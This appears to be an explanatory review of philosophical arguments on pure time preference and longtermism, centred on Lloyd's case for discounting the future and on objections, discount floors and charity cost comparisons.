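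It is also unclear why the laws of nature should decide which burdens people share. The woman in the bunker can do almost nothing about the next seventy years except deactivate a missile. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2024) ask why the tie should not instead depend on the burdens people actually bear.

They also explain why Lloyd would want to avoid that answer. In one case, George and his ex-wife Jane no longer have special duties to each other, but both have duties to their children, their dog and their maid. Jane and their daughter Judy are caught in a fire, and George can save only one of them. He has more actual duties in common with Jane than with Judy, so the revised view could imply that he should save Jane. Beard and Kaczmarek think this is preposterous. Lloyd told them that he had chosen physical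 possibility partly because of such cases.

But if physically possible burdens count, so do burdens that nobody actually has. People alive today might have owned slaves and would then have owed reparations to those they had enslaved, a duty that later generations could not share with them. Beard and Kaczmarek find it absurd that we should owe one another more because we could have been partners in crime. They do think that shared burdens can create special ties when people actually work together, for example on projects that take several generations.

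Lloyd's argument also leaves out anyone who is not a moral agent. Animals have no duties, so they have no region of moral concern and get no extra weight for being near in time. The same seems to be true of infants. If the two missiles in Bunker were aimed at nurseries, the overlap would give the woman no reason to save the children in the earlier attack. Lloyd accepts that, other things being equal, his argument gives us stronger duties to agents than to beings who lack agency. This would hold even if the agent were an adult five hundred years from now and the other being were a baby today. His argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the one he set out to defend, which was that nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save.

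Beard and Kaczmarek think Lloyd's picture contains a better reason to favour people who are near in time. Because causes work only forwards, only people alive now can help people alive now, whereas both we and later generations can help future people. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that can be crossed only from A to B. Miners in A can help people in both shafts, but miners in B can help only those in B. If all the miners cared equally about everyone, those in B would receive more care in total, so the miners in A should give some priority to their own shaft. This reason depends on other people being willing to help later, and Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge that they have no answer yet for a case in which we know that nobody will.

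### The frozen universe

Riedener offers a case in which a long time passes and nothing else changes. Suppose the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on, without anyone noticing. The freeze doesn't seem to give you any less reason to buy a present today for your partner's upcoming birthday, although the birthday is now more than a thousand years away.

Lloyd could reply that only certain duties weaken with time and that the duty to buy presents is not one of them. But the same problem arises if your partner will need medicine in the morning. At a constant δ of 1.5%, the thousand years would divide the weight of your partner's life by about three million. That seems absurd, and even a smaller reduction would be hard to justify.

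The example also shows that Lloyd's definition of Robust Temporalism may not fit his argument for it. By his definition, the freeze puts your partner a thousand years away. But nothing happens in those years, so they contain no events that you can influence and your partner cannot. If the shared burden consists of events, the freeze does not change it. Lloyd could then agree with Riedener, but he would have to give up the claim that time itself always matters.

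Riedener concludes that if we should care less about future people, the reason must be something that usually accompanies distance in time. Relationships are the most obvious candidate. Through the world economy, many people alive today have benefited us, and we have harmed many others, so we may owe them gratitude or compensation. The political philosopher Avner de-Shalit similarly thinks we should give priority to people nearer in time to the extent that they are more likely to belong to the same moral community, a view Lloyd distinguishes from his own. On such views, the frozen millennium makes no difference, because your partner is still your partner when it ends.

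### Why the discount needs a floor

Lloyd agrees that no discount should shrink people's claims to nothing. At a constant 1.5% rate, saving one person now would outweigh saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now. A lower rate only postpones the problem. At 0.26%, which is enough to justify saving Town One, one person would outweigh a billion after about 8,000 years. Lloyd thinks we should never choose the one over the billion, however distant the billion are. The discount factor must therefore level off at a positive floor.

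His account of special obligations leads to the same conclusion. As in Parfit's objection about kinship, the general duty we owe to everybody remains after the special tie has faded. Neither argument settles how high the floor should be. If the duty to save grows in proportion to the number of people, the example of the billion people requires only that the floor be no lower than one billionth.

A floor makes the difficulty about infants worse. Since they get no extra weight for nearness, we would owe a baby today only the general duty we owe to people in the remotest future. If the floor were 1/100, the duty to save one adult stranger today would be as strong as the duty to save a hundred babies. Lloyd could extend the tie to anyone who will later become a moral agent, but animals would still get no extra weight.

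A discount rate that falls over time helps Lloyd answer the philosopher James Wilson. Wilson considers whether a public health service should buy an expensive patented drug now or wait ten years for the patent to expire, when the same money would save more people. He estimates that pure time preference would typically justify buying now only if the rate were 3% or more. He rejects such a rate because, even at 3%, benefits a century away would count for only about a twentieth as much as present ones. Lloyd replies that the rate could be 3% for the first decade and much lower afterwards.

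Lloyd's view leads to dynamic inconsistency. He cannot use Mogensen's defense that different generations are different people, because his view can make one person reverse her own plans. He admits that it sounds odd for a moral saint, who knows she will always do what she ought to do, to have a moral reason to restrict her own future choices.

He defends the possibility with a story about a man who inherits money and sets up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist who has devoted her life to ancient Mesopotamia, so he wants the foundation to support a museum of her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and he will then marry a cancer researcher. At that point his strongest obligations will be to his second wife, and he will have reason to spend the money on her research. Today he has reason to write a charter that prevents him from doing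 so.

Lloyd says the man has some moral reason to bind himself, though other reasons may outweigh it. The man might reserve only part of the money for the museum. He might also promise his first wife that the museum will always be funded, which would give his later self a reason to follow the plan. But until he makes such a promise, what he ought to do now conflicts with what he will later have reason to do.

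The man's obligations might not change in this way. Many people would think that a widower who took the museum's money for his second wife's laboratory had wronged his first wife, whether or not he had made a promise. Even if his obligations do change, they change because he has remarried. The woman in the bunker, however, could reverse her plan just because both attacks had come closer, with the same two towns at stake and no new information. Lloyd can say that coming closer in time itself changes her relationship to the towns, but this will persuade only people who already think that nearness in time matters.

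## Whether the discount is steep enough to change longtermist priorities (2019–2026)

Longtermists argue from numbers. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill gave a deliberately cautious estimate in 2019, which Lloyd quotes. They assumed that ten billion people will live in each century and that civilisation has at least a 1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now. A billion years is ten million centuries, which gives

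0.01 × 10,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 = 10¹⁵

expected future people, where "expected" means that each possible number counts in proportion to its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, lowered the chance to 0.1% and still arrived at 10¹⁴. If people settled even one in ten thousand of the Milky Way's solar systems, each with the Earth's population, for a billion years, there would be 10²⁴.

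Greaves and colleagues add the moral claim that a person's suffering matters equally whenever it happens. They think we should clearly save two people from torture in a hundred years rather than one person from torture in ten. That judgment counts against Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, since any rate above about 0.8% favours saving the one. But it is compatible with the 0.26% that was enough to justify saving Town One in Lloyd's bunker case.

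### What a floor adds up to

If population and welfare stay constant and δ is a steady 1.5%, the weights on all future years add up to 1/0.015, or about 67. The whole future, however long it lasts, then matters no more than about 67 years at today's weight.

Suppose instead that the discount factor falls by the same 1.5% a year until it reaches 1/500, which takes about 417 years, and then stays there. Each later year then adds 1/500 of the value of a present year. After roughly 33,000 of these later years, their total value exceeds that of the first 417 years, and it keeps growing.

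| How long the future lasts | Total weight at a steady 1.5%, in present years | Total weight with a floor of 1/500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 67 | 68 |
| 100,000 years | 67 | 266 |
| 1 million years | 67 | 2,066 |
| 1 billion years | 67 | about 2 million |

The two discounts are almost indistinguishable over a thousand years, but over a million years the one with a floor gives the future thirty times as much weight. If each future person counts for 1/500 as much as a person today, 10¹⁵ future people count for as much as two trillion people today, or 250 times the world's population. The floor would have to be about 1/125,000 for them to count for no more than everyone now alive.

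### Excessive sacrifice

Mogensen draws a similar conclusion about his own view. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* he argues that the discount factor plausibly never falls below 1/500, so very large populations in the far future could still dominate our decisions about investment. Discounting for kinship therefore does not remove Arrow's worry about excessive sacrifice. Arrow had calculated that with a δ of zero, the present generation should save at least two thirds of its income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain".

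The Ramsey formula shows how such a figure can arise. If all output comes from capital, which earns a return r, and people save a share s of output, the economy grows at g = s × r. With δ = 0, the formula becomes r = η × s × r, so s = 1/η. If η is 1.5, people should save two thirds of output.

A positive δ lowers the savings rate to (1 − δ/r)/η. With a return of 5%, Nordhaus's constant 1.5% would lower it only to 47%. Raising η to 3 would lower it further, to a third, even with no pure time preference. Mogensen mentions this kind of remedy, along with different assumptions about technical progress, but he thinks we may have to accept very great sacrifices.

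A higher η does less to weaken the case for longtermism, however. It reduces the value of making rich descendants richer, but extinction would deprive people of their whole lives. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, notes that philosophers had assumed that, under utilitarianism, we should help people now living in extreme poverty. He argues that improving the long-term future seems to take priority instead. A useful test of any discount is whether it would reverse that priority.

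### Malaria nets or pandemic prevention

Lloyd applies this test to a philanthropist with $3,500. She could give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and save one life on average. Or she could fund biosecurity, work to prevent engineered pandemics and similar dangers. Lloyd takes his costs from Greaves and MacAskill, who cite an estimate that biosecurity costs between $0.10 and $100 per expected year of future life. At the lowest figure, a seventy-year life costs $7, so her donation would add 500 expected lives.

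Lloyd grants, for the sake of argument, that creating someone with a good life is as important as saving someone's life. If the donation prevented extinction, nearly all the people who existed because of it would live so far in the future that their weight would be close to the floor. The nets are therefore the better choice if the floor is below 1/500 by more than a small margin. Lloyd finds a floor that low reasonably plausible, since the duty to save one person from dying tomorrow might well be stronger than the duty to save 500 people from dying in a million years.

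His threshold is very sensitive to the costs:

| Alternative to the nets | Cost per expected future life | Floor below which the nets win |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity at $0.10 per life-year | $7 | 1/500 |
| The same, if the future is a thousand times larger | $0.007 | 1/500,000 |
| Asteroid defence at $2.50 per life-year | $175 | 1/20 |
| Biosecurity at $100 per life-year | $7,000 | The nets win with no discount at all |

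The price of saving a life through nets matters less. If it were $5,000 instead of $3,500, the threshold in the first row would move only from 1/500 to about 1/714. Greaves and colleagues, using 2020 figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimate that the best short-term charities save about four lives per £10,000. Lloyd's concession about creating lives also matters, because someone who thinks creating a good life is a tenth as important as saving one would prefer the nets at any floor below 1/50.

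The size of the future is a bigger problem for Lloyd. A 1% chance of the interstellar future described above would raise the expected population to 10²², ten million times the cautious estimate. If the benefits of biosecurity rose by the same factor, $3,500 spent on it would add five billion expected lives. Lloyd thinks we should never save one person today over a billion people, however distant they are, so on those numbers his own view would favour biosecurity.

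The comparison also leaves out people already alive. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence by 0.001%. With 10¹⁴ expected future people, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the same donation to the best short-term charities would save four. A floor below 1/2,500 would reverse the result.

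However, if the catastrophe would also kill the eight billion people now alive, the £1 billion would save 80,000 of them in expectation, at £12,500 each. Even if future people count for nothing, that is only five times the cost of saving a life through the best short-term charities.

The case for asteroid defence, by contrast, rests almost entirely on later generations. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. It would save 4,000 present people in expectation, at $5 million each. Discounting future people makes much less difference to the case for reducing dangers that are both likely and close.

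### Which strangers a donor may favour

Lloyd's comparison would have a different result if the philanthropist discounted for kinship. If, like the Norwegian taxpayer, she is unrelated to the children who would benefit, kinship gives her no reason to prefer one of them to 500 future people. If some of the 500 are her descendants, kinship gives her a slight reason to favour biosecurity. Lloyd's view can support the nets because the children are near to her in time, whoever their parents are.

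Under global collectivism, humanity as a whole would be deciding, and today's children could get extra weight as members of the group. But if Mogensen is right that the discount factor should never fall below 1/500, the 500 future lives would still count for at least as much as the one life saved now. On the asteroid figures, humanity could still favour the nets, because a discount factor below 1/20 would be enough. An individual donor could appeal to this reason only if humanity's partiality also determined what individuals ought to do, which Mogensen leaves open.

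Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that concern for future wellbeing should decline over time, for reasons that include equality and special duties. Their case of the two mineshafts gives us a reason to leave many of the problems of the year 2500 to people who live closer to that time, but it applies less easily to extinction. If humanity dies out this century, no later generation will be able to help, so whether anyone lives in 2500 depends partly on what we do now.

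### Authenticity and meaning

Riedener thinks that ties such as kinship, gratitude or friendship could not weaken the longtermist argument enough, because none of them reduces the concern we owe to strangers. We would owe people in Ukraine considerable concern even if we had no ties to them, and if we could affect a quadrillion such strangers, the concern we owed them would outweigh almost anything else.

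Riedener mentions Lloyd's paper alongside these views, but this objection does not work against Lloyd in the same way. Lloyd can give people in the far future less weight than living strangers, who are near to us in time. Riedener has to rely on the frozen universe example against Lloyd.

Riedener therefore looks for features of far-future people that could justify caring less about them than about living strangers. His paper appeared as a preprint in March 2023 and was published in 2025 as one of the critical chapters in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad.

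One of Riedener's reasons is authenticity. He imagines Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who finds meditation tedious, does not really understand the philosophy she teaches, and feels at home only in her modern dance classes. Riedener thinks something is wrong with organising her life around a value she does not appreciate, and that we would be in a similar position if we devoted ourselves to the far future. People in a million years might sense magnetic fields and go to performances in which artists move magnets around them. We could want their lives to go well in the abstract, but we could not appreciate what made those lives good.

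The other reason concerns meaning. Egan donates sperm in Buenos Aires, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Riedener thinks Imani's life gives more meaning to Djamila's than to Egan's, because her friendships, her virtues and even her accordion playing reflect the way Djamila brought her up. This would be true even if Egan could have predicted how well Imani would do. Our influence on people in the far future is more like Egan's, since countless events we cannot foresee will shape their lives.

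Riedener acknowledges that these arguments depend on two controversial assumptions: that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods such as friendship and achievement, and that life in the far future will be radically different from ours. If only pleasure matters, we can care about future pleasure authentically without knowing what will cause it. And if there is a one in ten thousand chance that people go on living much as we do, an expected future population of 10¹⁵ still includes, in expectation, 100 billion people whose lives we could appreciate. Riedener replies that so little change over hundreds of thousands of years is very unlikely, and that our influence on those people would still be too accidental to add much meaning to our lives.

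We also may not have to appreciate a good to care authentically about someone who enjoys it. A grandmother can wholeheartedly want her grandson to enjoy music that she can't stand. Riedener could answer that the grandmother knows and loves her grandson, while nobody knows anyone who will live in a million years. But that answer makes her care depend largely on her relationship to him, and we do not know most living strangers either.

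Riedener suggests that authenticity and meaning sometimes give our contemporaries priority regardless of the numbers, rather than acting as another discount factor. Even if we gave far-future people a hundred thousand times less weight, he says, a large enough number of them would still dominate. He objects to a life in which every choice depends on the far future and the people around us matter only when the long-term effects are tied. But most people now do nothing specifically for the far future, so they could do a good deal more without making their lives inauthentic or meaningless.

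Riedener's main example is the United States deciding between aid to Ukraine and research on AI safety. On the longtermist view he criticises, the 43 million Ukrainians would be practically irrelevant to the decision. He thinks the government should spend more on AI safety, but should also help Ukraine for the sake of the people there. When he wrote, American aid to Ukraine had reached $68 billion, while recent estimates put yearly world spending on reducing existential risk from AI at $10 million to $50 million.

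The example does not fit his argument very well. Leah's and Djamila's lives can be more or less authentic or meaningful, but it is unclear what authenticity or meaning would be for a federal budget. Preventing an AI catastrophe could also save Ukrainians and everyone else now alive, so a government could fund it for their sake. His argument is more persuasive about how individuals should choose careers and spend their time.

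### The argument from high stakes

Longtermists have a reply to the view that morality permits us to favour people close to us. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend one claim about which actions have the best effects and another about what we ought to do (Thornley, *Summary*). To get from the first to the second, they rely on a principle about high stakes. According to this principle, we ought to choose an option that is at least close to the best when one option would have enormously better effects than another, no serious moral rule forbids it, and our permissions to favour our own interests and projects are minor by comparison.

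Greaves and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shallow pond. If a child asks you to wade in and fetch her football, you may refuse and keep your clothes dry, even if her joy would outweigh your annoyance, but you must go in if she is drowning. They think preventing pandemics is more like saving the drowning child, because it does many times more good than the best short-term projects and requires little extra personal sacrifice.

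This is a good reply to someone who would rather spend the money on herself. Lloyd's philanthropist, however, gives away $3,500 whichever charity she chooses. She has reason to buy nets because she has a stronger duty to people near her in time, and that duty grows with the number of people she can save. At a floor of 1/1,000, the 500 distant lives count for half a life against the one she could save now. If she gives a thousand times as much, she can save 500,000 distant lives, which count for 500, or 1,000 lives now, so the nets are still twice as good. To change the result, longtermists need a future with more people, a cheaper way to protect it or a higher floor.

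In his 2019 working paper *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting the principle. He also thinks the non-identity problem may prevent us from inferring duties to improve the far future from the value of doing so. The drowning child will be worse off if you don't help, but neglecting the far future may leave hardly anyone there worse off.

Heikkinen (2022) challenges the claim that longtermism is compatible with a wide range of moral theories in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. On anti-aggregative views, many small claims together do not always outweigh one large claim. A child who will die of malaria without a net has a very strong claim to be helped. A donation to biosecurity may give each possible future person only a minute chance of benefiting, and someone who holds an anti-aggregative view may refuse to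 add those chances together. Such a view could favour helping the child even if future people's welfare has full weight.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Greaves and MacAskill's principle is extremely modest. It notes that moderate opponents of consequentialism already let very high stakes override even the most serious moral rules. It also argues that good people want to act well, beyond merely doing their duty, and so may have decisive reason to choose the best option even if nobody would call it obligatory. Lloyd's philanthropist can agree with all of this and still buy the nets if she thinks that nearness in time gives her the stronger reason.
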